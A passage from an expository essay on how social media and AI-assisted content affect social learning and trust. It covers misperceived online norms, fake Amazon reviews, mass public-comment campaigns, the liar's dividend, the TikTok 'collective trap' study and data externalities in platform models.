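An algorithm that maximises engagement tends to promote PRIME information because people react to it. In The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows*, Brady calls the result "functional misalignment" because social learning helps people cooperate and solve problems, while the algorithms select for engagement. For example, prestige is a poor guide to success if people can fake it online. According to Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by Social Media*, users who often see extreme views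 with lots of likes may come to think those views are common.

If this is right, platforms are profiting from people's habit of learning from one another. But the theory mainly combines existing findings, so it is only as strong as the studies behind them.

### Correcting the misperception

Lee and colleagues also tested a correction on 611 people. Half guessed how many Reddit accounts had posted toxic comments, then read two paragraphs that gave the real figure and similar findings. The others read about the history of Reddit. The correction put people in a better mood, made them think that Americans' morals were declining less, and made them more likely to realise that other people don't want harmful content either. But it didn't make them less cynical about people in general or more trusting.

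Lee and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so it is unclear whether the correction lasts. Brady and colleagues (2023) warn that people who see a skewed sample every time they log on might ignore accurate figures they read earlier.

The experiment by Charness and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They placed 320 people in networks of 20, where each person had one to four connections. In each round, everyone chose a number from 0 to 30. Each person earned the most by choosing the midpoint between everyone else's average choice and a personal target. People with more connections had higher targets, so they had reason to choose higher numbers.

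Some participants saw everyone's previous choices, and others saw only their neighbours' choices. All of them knew the network's structure, so the second group could have worked out that their neighbours were unrepresentative. Instead, they chose higher numbers than the first group, much as if their neighbours were typical. For example, if a person's target is 10 and everyone else averages 14, she should choose 12. If her neighbours average 20 and she treats them as typical, she will choose 15 and lose 3 of a possible 30 points.

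People kept making this mistake over 30 rounds, even after some had moved to a different position in the network and back. But nobody told them their sample was biased. A plain warning like the one Lee and colleagues used might work better than giving people the information they need to find the bias themselves.

### From exposure to belief to behaviour

A feed damages a norm if it shows people an unrepresentative sample of other people's behavior, the sample changes what they think is normal, and this belief changes what they do.

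There is strong evidence that feeds are unrepresentative. A few accounts do most of the political posting, and Milli and colleagues' audit found that Twitter's ranking added anger and hostility. But a small group can produce most of the harmful content without it filling anyone's feed. Posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but were only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*.

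People clearly hold mistaken beliefs about other users, but it is less clear that feeds cause them. In the first study by Lee and colleagues, people who spent more time on Reddit or social media made guesses about other users that were neither significantly more nor less accurate. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups of all kinds, because they hedge towards the middle when they are unsure. Brady and colleagues' experiments show that a feed can change beliefs about an unfamiliar network, but on real platforms people often already know something about other users.

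The evidence is weakest for the step from belief to behaviour. The studies by Lee and colleagues and by Brady and colleagues (2023) measured beliefs and feelings, not what people went on to post. The 2021 experiments and the network game did measure behaviour, but the researchers rewarded participants for matching other people.

The best field evidence comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who hid toxic posts from people and found that those people's own posts became less toxic. A change in what people thought was normal may not have been the cause.

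Attempts to change behaviour through norms have had mixed results. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) found that correcting a misperceived norm about climate change increased support for climate policies in countries with looser social norms, but not in those with stricter ones. In Oswald and colleagues' Reddit communities, reminders to stay civil had no detectable effect on who took part or how toxic the comments were, though the comments were already mild.

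If false beliefs do change behaviour, they can partly come true. Suppose 50 ordinary users in the earlier example see so much hostility that they become hostile themselves. They post no more often than before, but their posts now get the threefold boost, so hostile posts rise from 48% to 53% of what people see. If 200 ordinary users stop posting instead, that share rises to 54%, although nobody has become more hostile. Oswald and colleagues' finding about silent users fits the second case, but people already inclined to stay silent may instead have been quicker to see the discussions as toxic.

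### Offline politics and the news

Distorted norms also have sources outside feeds. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on American Twitter during the 2020 election year. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026) reports that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face, and that online hostility is worse in less equal and less democratic countries.

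Lee and colleagues suggest that negative news coverage of social media could be another reason people think so many users are toxic. People also misjudge norms that have little to do with online behaviour. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) found that people in all 11 countries studied overestimated how many others were sceptical about climate change, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil.

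These findings make it unlikely that feeds are the main cause of every misperceived norm, but feeds can still make matters worse. Rasmussen and Petersen also found that users in the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified the effect of offline events, and that divisive events drew in people who had not been disposed to hostility. A ranking that favours replies would help such reactions spread.

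People may also find it harder to discount a feed than a newspaper, because they know that editors chose the newspaper's stories, whereas a feed looks more like ordinary people talking to each other. Researchers could test this by showing different groups the same event through a news bulletin, a ranked feed or a random sample of posts, then asking each group what most people think about it.

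## Trust: how deceptive senders profit from honest ones

People who learn that a feed misrepresents others can stop using it as a guide. Caution does more harm when some messages are deliberate lies, because a receiver who can't tell the lies from the truth has to treat every message alike, so honest senders lose credibility along with the liars.

Liars also depend on honest senders, as the man with the forged charity badge depended on genuine collectors.

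### When listening stops paying

Suppose a receiver gains 1 by acting on a true message and loses 4 by acting on a false one. If a share *q* of the messages is true, acting on one is worth, on average,

*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 4

If receivers gain 1 unit by acting on a true message and lose 4 by acting on a false one, they benefit from acting on every message only when more than 80% are true. When 850 of 1,000 messages are true, they gain 850 and lose 600, a net gain of 250. When 800 are true, they gain 800 and lose 800. When fewer are true, they do better to ignore every message, and honest senders lose their audience.

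The 850 true messages alone give receivers a gain of 850. If deceivers add false messages, each one reduces that gain by 4. After 212 false messages the gain is only 2, and one more makes listening a net loss. Receivers therefore lose nearly all the value of the channel before they have any reason to stop listening.

A single deceiver who controlled all the false messages would stop at 212 to avoid losing the audience. Many competing deceivers have no such reason to stop, because the others will use up any trust that one of them spares.

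In practice the audience would shrink more gradually, because people have different amounts at stake. Someone who gains 1 from a true message and loses 1 from a false one can keep listening as long as more than half are true, while someone who loses 9 from a false one needs more than 90% to be true. Some people also don't realise that messages may be false. Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* models a market with such people, in which fake reviews persuade because they blend in with real ones.

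With a filter that catches 90% of false messages, a channel can receive ten times as many of them without more getting through. But if software also cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, deceivers pay no more than before for each message that gets through.

### The market for fake Amazon reviews

The best-documented case, fake Amazon reviews, predates chatbots. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with roughly 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got a refund from the seller through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

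Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting in this way. After recruitment began, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers also advertised more and cut prices, so the reviews may not explain the whole increase. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews en masse. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period got no boost in positive reviews, and comparing them with other sellers who had bought reviews showed that fake reviews did increase sales.

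After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell below their starting level and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that many customers had bought something worse than they expected, and that the fake reviews were not just a harmless way for good new products to get noticed.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) tested whether shoppers could tell which Amazon sellers had bought fake reviews. In the study, 401 people looked at product pages and were paid more for better guesses. They suspected honest sellers nearly as much as dishonest ones, estimating on average a 39% chance that honest sellers had bought fake reviews and a 42% chance that dishonest sellers had. In a smaller follow-up, people who read the reviews did no better, with estimates of 34.8% and 35.2%.

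The researchers then built a statistical model of the market, in which fake reviews increased sales of products whose sellers bought them by 25.4% and reduced sales of honest sellers' products by 4.1%. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* gives slightly larger figures from a later version, 27.2% and 4.4%.

They also simulated what would happen if fake reviews and mistrust occurred separately, with sellers free to change their prices:

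| Simulated market | Change in shoppers' welfare | Honest sellers' profits | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes, shoppers trust ratings | | $86.7m | $18.77m |
| Fakes, shoppers trust ratings | −0.79% | $83.9m | $18.90m |
| No fakes, shoppers distrust ratings | +0.15% | $85.2m | $18.44m |
| Fakes, shoppers distrust ratings | −0.68% | $82.4m | $18.59m |

Mistrust lowers honest sellers' profits by 1.7% even when nobody is cheating. Shoppers gain slightly because good sellers cut their prices when ratings no longer set them apart. The threshold model has no prices, so it leaves out this benefit.

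Amazon earns the most when shoppers trust ratings that are partly fake. When some reviews are fake and shoppers mistrust the ratings, removing the fakes without shoppers noticing would cut Amazon's revenue by 0.8%. If shoppers noticed and trusted the ratings again, revenue would rise by 1.0%. Gandhi and colleagues say in the text of their 2024 draft that Amazon earns slightly more with fake reviews than without them, but by these figures it earns less. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, which fits the figures better.

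The losses to shoppers look small partly because most sales in the model go to honest products. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* describes an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products, one of them inferior. Gandhi and colleagues report its estimate of the loss as 12 cents per dollar spent. The experiment fixed prices, so honest sellers could not reduce the harm by charging less.

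### Reviews written with AI

Pangram, which sells detection software and has an interest in the problem, published its estimate as *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*. A study described in TechRadar found that just over 5% of reviews in some product categories were AI-generated. Of the reviews it identified as AI-generated, 74% gave five stars, compared with 56% of the others.

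Neither figure measures fraud, because honest customers may use a chatbot to tidy up their reviews and paid reviewers may write their own. In the study TechRadar describes, 93% of the suspected reviews were "verified purchases", meaning Amazon had a record of the sale. This is weak evidence of honesty because the recruits in the Facebook groups also bought the products. In He and colleagues' data, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted were verified purchases, as were 96% of those it kept.

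AI probably saves these fraudsters less than it saves people who fake other kinds of message. The main cost of a fake Amazon review was the product, typically about $24, and the recruited reviewer needed an account with a history of reviews. A chatbot saves only a few minutes of writing. AI could make a much bigger difference on sites that accept reviews from anyone, where writing is most of the work.

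Detectors of AI-written text can score almost perfectly on material similar to their training data. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained a detector that scored 99.98% on a measure combining how many AI-written reviews it caught with how many of the reviews it flagged were AI-written. It performed worse on a separate collection of Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

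Tests of fake-review detectors can also overstate their accuracy. Researchers often compare fake reviews by paid volunteers with supposedly genuine ones from Amazon. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) found that software separated reviews from the two sources almost as well when both sets were truthful, because it was largely detecting where a review came from.

Patterns of behaviour may be harder to disguise than wording. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) looks for products with suspicious networks of reviewers. Sellers who recruit reviewers from the same Facebook groups tend to get many of the same people, however natural each review sounds. Amazon says it combines language models with software that analyses such relationships, and it can use data that outsiders don't have. It also checks reviews before publication, according to BeautyMatter's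 *AI-Generated Content Raises Concerns over Authenticity of Amazon Beauty Reviews* (2025). Outsiders can't tell how many fakes these checks stop, because they never see the reviews Amazon blocks.

AI can also spread fake reviews that people wrote by hand. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that Amazon's automatic summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The summaries pick out common themes, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. A shopper who reads only the summary may therefore get a more distorted picture than one who reads the reviews.

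### Flooding public channels

Some channels can fail even if nobody lies, because someone has to read each message to find out whether it is useful. For example, open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to, often depends on volunteers to check bug reports from strangers. If a report takes half an hour to check and a good one saves five hours of work, checking saves time overall when more than one report in ten is good.

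If 20 of 100 reports are good, the volunteers spend 50 hours and save 100. If chatbots then help people send another 300 plausible but useless reports, which the senders may believe are helpful, the volunteers have to spend 200 hours to save the same 100. They would do better to close the channel, and then nobody would read the 20 good reports.

Officials running public consultations also have to spend time reading what people send, and they may treat the number of comments as a sign of what people want. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after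 flood of comments* (2026) reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The agency acknowledged that five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false.

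It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, and said the company contacted more than half a million people. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but there were other pressures. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the original newspaper report, reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked for a formal investigation in March 2026.

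The evidence of fabrication is stronger in a US Department of Labor consultation on retirement savings. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, describes more than 12,000 supportive comments that followed five templates and arrived in nearly equal daily numbers for a week. Some carried the names of people who had died. Nothing indicates that the sender used AI, and the repeated wording helped expose the campaign. A language model could have removed that clue by rewording every comment for very little money.

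Fake comments are not new. A 2017 Wall Street Journal investigation found thousands of comments submitted to federal agencies under invented or stolen names, according to Straight Arrow News' *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*.

Until September 2026, a person could even fake a large number of public comments without writing them. The federal website regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one total from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

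The damage depends partly on how officials use the comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that federal rulemaking law focuses on the arguments in comments and does not require agencies to consider how many they receive. If an agency weighs only the arguments, a thousand copies of one argument only add reading time. An elected board may be easier to sway, because its members have reason to care how many voters are angry.

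By making text easier to write, AI also helps people who have something real to say. Chen (2026) reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold by September 2026, and attributes this to ordinary people using AI (*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*). The article is from a minor news site, so both claims need confirmation. But if more people with genuine grievances can now write a clear complaint, much of the increase is a benefit, provided the bureau has enough staff to handle it.

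### The liar's dividend

People can also profit directly from distrust by dismissing true evidence as fake, a benefit called the *liar's dividend*. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos".

Suppose a voter will turn against a politician only if she is at least 80% sure that a damaging recording is genuine. The politician denies it, but he would do so whether or not it was real, so she learns nothing from his denial and has to go by how common fakes are. If one such recording in 100 is fake, she is 99% sure and turns against him. If 30 in 100 are fake, she is only 70% sure and he keeps her vote, even if the recording is genuine. He benefits from other people's forgeries without making any himself. He also benefits if she merely believes that fakes are common, so exaggerated warnings about them could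 help him.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments conducted in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely claimed the report was fake.

After written reports, the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and by 0.21 when it blamed political opponents. In the first study, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

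False claims worked better than silence or an apology, but the researchers say only that they worked at least as well as a simple denial. Much of the gain may therefore come simply from denying the story, and public worry about fakes may add fairly little.

It was also unclear whether people believed the politicians. In the study with the clearest question, belief that the politician had made the offensive remark fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier studies found no significant change in belief. People may support a politician who fights back even if they suspect he is lying.

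The claims failed against video evidence in three of four tests. AI-generated video has become far more realistic and familiar since 2022, so the same experiment could give a different result today.

### Has trust in general fallen?

Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect. This doesn't rule out long-term damage, because each participant saw only one or two claims. Trust was also low to begin with. Among people who saw a scandal but no false claim, 23% to 33% said they trusted the media, depending on the study.

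Trust in reviews hasn't obviously collapsed either. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports a January survey of more than 1,000 US consumers, commissioned by the marketing company Omnisend. In the survey, 84% said they trusted online product reviews, and 33% said they trusted them more than they had two years earlier. If fake reviews have become more common, people who still trust reviews are easier to exploit.

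Americans' trust in their federal government fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, decades before social media, so low trust in institutions today doesn't show that platforms or AI caused it. Better evidence would be a larger fall in trust among people who encountered more AI-made deception than among otherwise similar people who encountered less.

So far, the evidence supports only the claim that deception damages trust in particular channels. Amazon shoppers, for instance, suspect honest sellers of buying reviews. Nobody has shown that this suspicion makes people trust neighbours, doctors or courts less.

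### Verification and reputation

Verification protects a channel if it makes false messages harder to send than true ones. Amazon's "verified purchase" label was meant to do this, but sellers got around it by refunding reviewers for their purchases. A reviewer's long record is harder to buy, because a platform that catches one fake review can give less weight to all the account's other reviews.

How quickly a platform removes fake reviews matters as much as how accurately it identifies them. Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews for the products in He and colleagues' study, but this took more than 100 days on average, and the boost to ratings lasted only two to four weeks. Most sellers had therefore already made their extra sales. The mass deletion shows that faster enforcement can work, because sellers who had recently bought reviews lost the boost they had paid for.

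Public bodies could ask people to confirm a comment when they send it, which should work better than contacting them months later. The Southern California agency is considering a secure comment portal. On 4 September 2026, Regulations.gov removed its question about how many people a file represented, and a week later it relabelled the total. Independent checks can help when a recording is disputed. Schiff and colleagues found in a further experiment that a fact-check could eliminate the liar's dividend.

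These remedies have drawbacks. Identity checks may discourage people who need anonymity, such as an employee criticising her employer's plans. Reputation systems favour established senders. In Gandhi and colleagues' survey, people were most suspicious of highly rated products, especially those with few reviews, but good new products also have high ratings and few reviews. Identity checks also establish only who sent a message, so a real person can still lie or let a campaign write for her.

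The organisation that runs a channel may also prefer seeming to check content over actually checking it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in Gandhi and colleagues' model, a platform would earn the most by convincing shoppers that it polices fake reviews strictly while removing only enough to be believed. Shoppers can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they can't easily detect this. Someone outside the company would have to test the reviews that remain.

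## Why users cannot leave one by one

Anyone who dislikes what a platform does to her attention, or to the people around her, can delete her account, but most people don't. Someone deciding whether to delete her account compares having one with being without one while everyone else stays. She may keep it and still prefer that the platform didn't exist. Her staying is therefore weak evidence that the platform benefits her, though economists often interpret it that way.

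### Two inequalities

In a *collective trap*, each person prefers to use a product given that others use it, but many would prefer that nobody did. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's payoff from using the product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) her payoff from staying off it. She is trapped if

*u*(1, *X*) > *u*(0, *X*) and *u*(1, *X*) < *u*(0, 0)

Both can hold only if *u*(0, *X*) is lower than *u*(0, 0), so other people's use must make her worse off when she stays away. Economists usually assume that other people's use doesn't affect someone who stays away, which would mean that nobody can be trapped.

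Suppose a student's classmates arrange everything through one app. She rates life before the app at 0, life on the app with everyone else at −2, and life as the only one without it at −5. She uses the app because being the only one without it would be worse, and the company counts her as a satisfied customer even though she preferred life before the app. This could be true even if she has perfect self-control, unlike the impulsive users in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model.

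The harm to people who stay off an app also gives them a reason to join, whereas factory smoke doesn't give the neighbours a reason to build a factory.

### Putting a price on TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (American Economic Review, December 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for such a trap in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers asked students who used TikTok how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To give them a reason to answer carefully, the researchers said they would pick one student at random from each university and have a computer draw a sum to offer. If the student had accepted a lower amount in the survey, she would deactivate her account and receive the computer's sum. Otherwise, she would keep her account and get nothing.

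Under these rules, students do best by answering honestly. Suppose a student needs at least $50. If she says she needs $80 and the computer draws $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says she needs $30 and the computer draws $40, she gives up something worth $50 to her for $40.

The researchers then asked her the same question, but supposing they had also offered every other participating student at her university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked her to suppose she had been chosen to decide whether to switch off TikTok for all participating students, herself included, or leave things as they were. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss, so she didn't need to weigh their interests. If she preferred the switch-off, the researchers offered her cash to leave things as they were. If she turned down $20, they counted that as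 paying $20 for the switch-off. If she went back to TikTok early, the switch-off would end for everyone and she would receive nothing.

The table shows the average value of four weeks of access. A minus sign means that people would pay to be rid of it.

| What the students valued | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, others stay (users) | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, others asked to leave (users) | $39 | $37 |
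| The platform on campus (users) | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform on campus (non-users) | −$65 | −$39 |
| The platform on campus (both groups) | −$43 | −$9 |

The $43 that Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* is an average that includes non-users, so it is not what a typical TikTok user would pay. It combines 371 users, who would pay $24 on average, with 336 non-users, who would pay $65. Non-users made up 48% of this final sample but only 34% of the students who began the survey, partly because many users declined to take part. With non-users at 34%, the average would be about $38. The Instagram sample included only 25 non-users, so the $39 figure for them is a rough estimate.

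Users also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay to have TikTok switched off on campus, while 46% of Instagram users would pay to have Instagram switched off. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept the switch-off. The evidence for a trap is therefore much stronger for TikTok.

### Why a pledge might not hold

If a campus without TikTok is worth $0, the averages for TikTok users imply that using it along with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving alone costs a further $55, for a payoff of −$79. Staying on after the others have left is worth $39.

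| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | $39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

She does better by staying whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all left. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the students all promised to quit, each would have a reason to break the promise. Bursztyn and colleagues also doubt that helping people to coordinate would be enough alone. Some of them have since founded a company, Nomo, that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Nomo combines the breaks with other social activities, which could make leaving more attractive than it is in the table.

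The right-hand column is approximate because students knew that the others would be asked to leave, but not whether all of them would do so, and their friends elsewhere would still be on TikTok.

Even so, the $39 is surprisingly high. If people used TikTok only to avoid being left out on campus, an account should lose most of its value when the rest of the campus leaves, but it lost only 29% (21% for Instagram). Friends elsewhere may explain some of the remaining value. Another possibility is that many students enjoy using TikTok but dislike what it does to the people around them, as a driver can enjoy her own car and hate the traffic. Both inequalities can hold for such a student, but calling her "trapped" is misleading because she mainly wants other people to stop.

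The students gave mixed reasons for staying. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. For TikTok, addiction (33%) and entertainment (31%) were close behind. When asked how they would feel if they were the only one to leave, about a third said they wouldn't much mind, nearly as many as mentioned missing out.

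Addiction could explain some of the demand for a shared switch-off. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use. But people who only wanted help with self-control could deactivate alone, and most students wanted a substantial payment to do that. A shared switch-off may still be easier to stick to, so addiction and fear of missing out could reinforce each other.

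### How far to trust the valuations

The students who took part were not typical. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57% of participants said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so the preference is common but probably not a majority view even among the students the researchers reached. Participants were also mostly women, and they answered during the summer break, when apps may matter more because friends are apart. Older adults and children might answer quite differently.

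A four-week switch-off is short, and students could catch up afterwards with their accounts and contacts intact, so it may have seemed like a welcome break. They would lose more from a permanent one, but they would also have time to find other ways to keep in touch. Bursztyn and colleagues leave open whether people would support a longer switch-off.

The campus-wide switch-off was also unlikely to happen. The researchers said they would carry it out only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, but the recruitment company's panel included, on average, only about 7% of the undergraduates at the universities in the study. The researchers did not reach the target anywhere, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have come close to deception. On average, students in the Instagram and Maps surveys put the chance of reaching the target at about 45%. Those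 who thought it more likely were no keener to keep the platform, which suggests that doubts about the switch-off did not distort the answers much. But each student also had only a small chance of being the one to decide, so some may have expressed disapproval because they risked little by doing so.

To check for this, the researchers ran the same survey about navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students placed a positive value on having these apps on campus, so the questions don't automatically produce a negative answer. But students valued the apps less when asked about the whole campus than when asked about their own access. Some of the gap for TikTok and Instagram may therefore come from a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone use, though the gap was significantly larger for Instagram than for Maps.

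It is puzzling that users would pay more to switch off TikTok than Instagram, when only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% for Instagram. People may think differently about switching a platform off for a month on one campus than about removing it everywhere permanently. The dollar amounts are therefore a weak guide to how many people would want a platform gone for good.

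### Ranking or popularity

The experiment compared having a platform with not having it, under whatever ranking the platform used at the time. It can't show that engagement-based ranking causes the trap, because a chronological feed full of posts about friends' parties could also make people feel left out.

Popularity alone is not enough either. Almost every student in the Maps survey used navigation apps, but only 5% wanted a world without them. Staying off Maps may be inconvenient, but it doesn't exclude anyone from a conversation.

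Something like this trap may also arise with physical products. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned luxury-brand products said they would prefer a world without such brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, but the answers fit the idea that people buy some things partly to avoid falling behind.

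A company's design choices could make a trap worse, because it can attract users by making life harder for people who stay away. The 2026 brief notes that TikTok hides video comments, and X hides full threads, from people without an account. It also suggests that feeds and notifications may favour whatever people would most regret missing. If so, the company would be extracting value from people's need to keep up with one another. The brief includes no measurements of this, but uses the idea to argue for design rules and possibly taxes.

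Researchers could test the role of ranking by giving all users on some campuses a chronological feed and all users on others a ranked one for a term, then repeating the valuations. Changing the feeds of only a few students on each campus would miss most of the effect, because how left out a non-user feels depends on what everyone around her has seen.

### When other people's data gives you away

Someone who leaves a platform or refuses to share her data may gain less privacy than she expects. If the platform has records of what thousands of similar people clicked on, it needs only a few facts about her to guess what she would click on. This is a *data externality*, meaning that one person's data reveals something about others.

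*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys its users' data with money or a free service. The platform uses each user's data, which is noisy, to estimate something about her, such as her tastes. *Leaked information* is the amount by which the data reduces the platform's average squared error. For each unit leaked, the platform gains 1 and the user loses *v*, the value she places on privacy. If people's data revealed nothing about anyone else, users with *v* below 1 would sell and the rest would refuse, which would be the best outcome overall.

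Now suppose there are two users, Ana and Bea, whose tastes have a correlation of *ρ*. The platform's error about each of them starts at 1, and the noise in their data has the same variance as their tastes. If Ana alone shares her data, the error about her falls by 0.5. If Bea alone shares, the error about Ana still falls, by *ρ*²/2. If Bea has already shared, Ana's own data reduces it by only a further

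(2 − *ρ*²)² / (2(4 − *ρ*²))

With a correlation of 0.9, Bea's data leaks 0.41 units about Ana, and Ana's own data adds only 0.22 more. If Ana refuses to share, she withholds about a third of what the platform would otherwise learn about her. If her *v* is 1, she would want 0.50 for her data when Bea refuses, but only 0.22 when Bea shares.

This can lead both women to sell even when they value their privacy more than the platform values the information. Suppose *v* is 2 for each of them. If their tastes were unrelated, each would want 1.00 for information worth 0.50 to the platform, and neither would sell. With a correlation of 0.9, the platform can buy from both at 0.44 each. Ana's payoffs at that price are:

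| | Bea shares | Bea refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana shares | −0.81 | −0.56 |
| Ana refuses | −0.81 | 0 |

Once Bea shares, Ana loses 0.81 whether or not she sells, so a slightly higher offer persuades her to sell. The platform profits by 0.37, while the two users together lose 1.62. They may care a lot about privacy and still sell at a low price, just as a student may use TikTok and still wish it didn't exist.

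Unlike the TikTok users, Ana and Bea could keep a pact to refuse. If Bea refuses, Ana also does better by refusing. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when both outcomes are possible, the platform can bring about the one it prefers. But a pact fails if some people don't mind sharing their data. If Bea's *v* were only 0.5, she would sell her data anyway, and Ana would lose 0.81 even if she never signed up.

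A correlation of 0.9 between two people is very high. With a correlation of 0.3, Ana would withhold 91% of what the platform could learn from the two of them by refusing. But platforms have far more than two users. If a hundred people share their data, and the correlation between any two people's tastes is 0.3, she withholds only about half by refusing.

In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The model doesn't estimate how much real people value their privacy, which matters because sharing is good overall when *v* is below 1 for everyone. That may be the case when other viewers' histories help a newcomer find a film she likes.

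### Learning what looks better than it is

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the products platforms offer. In its model, a platform offers a user one of several products, and she learns only slowly how good it is. Some products have "glossiness", the researchers' term for features that make them seem better than they are. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains that the platform learns which products are glossy from the experiences of similar users. One user's disappointment with a product can therefore help the platform choose what to show the next user.

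The longer a product's gloss lasts, the more a platform can earn from it. In a simplified example, a plain product is worth 5 a week to a user and looks worth 5. A glossy one is worth 3 but looks worth 8 until she finds out, and the platform can charge whatever the product seems to be worth. Over ten weeks, the plain product earns 50. If the gloss lasts *k* weeks, the glossy one earns 8*k* + 3(10 − *k*), or 30 + 5*k*, so the platform earns more from it if she takes more than four weeks to find out. If she takes eight weeks, it earns 70 and she overpays by 40.

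In the full model, AI benefits consumers when glossiness fades quickly, but harms them through manipulation when glossiness lasts. A larger range of products can increase the harm, because the platform has more low-quality, glossy products to choose from. As with *Too Much Data*, this is theory, and it doesn't show how long the gloss lasts on real products. Honest reviews probably make the gloss fade sooner by warning later buyers, so fake reviews could make this kind of manipulation more profitable.

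### Knowledge sites and AI answers

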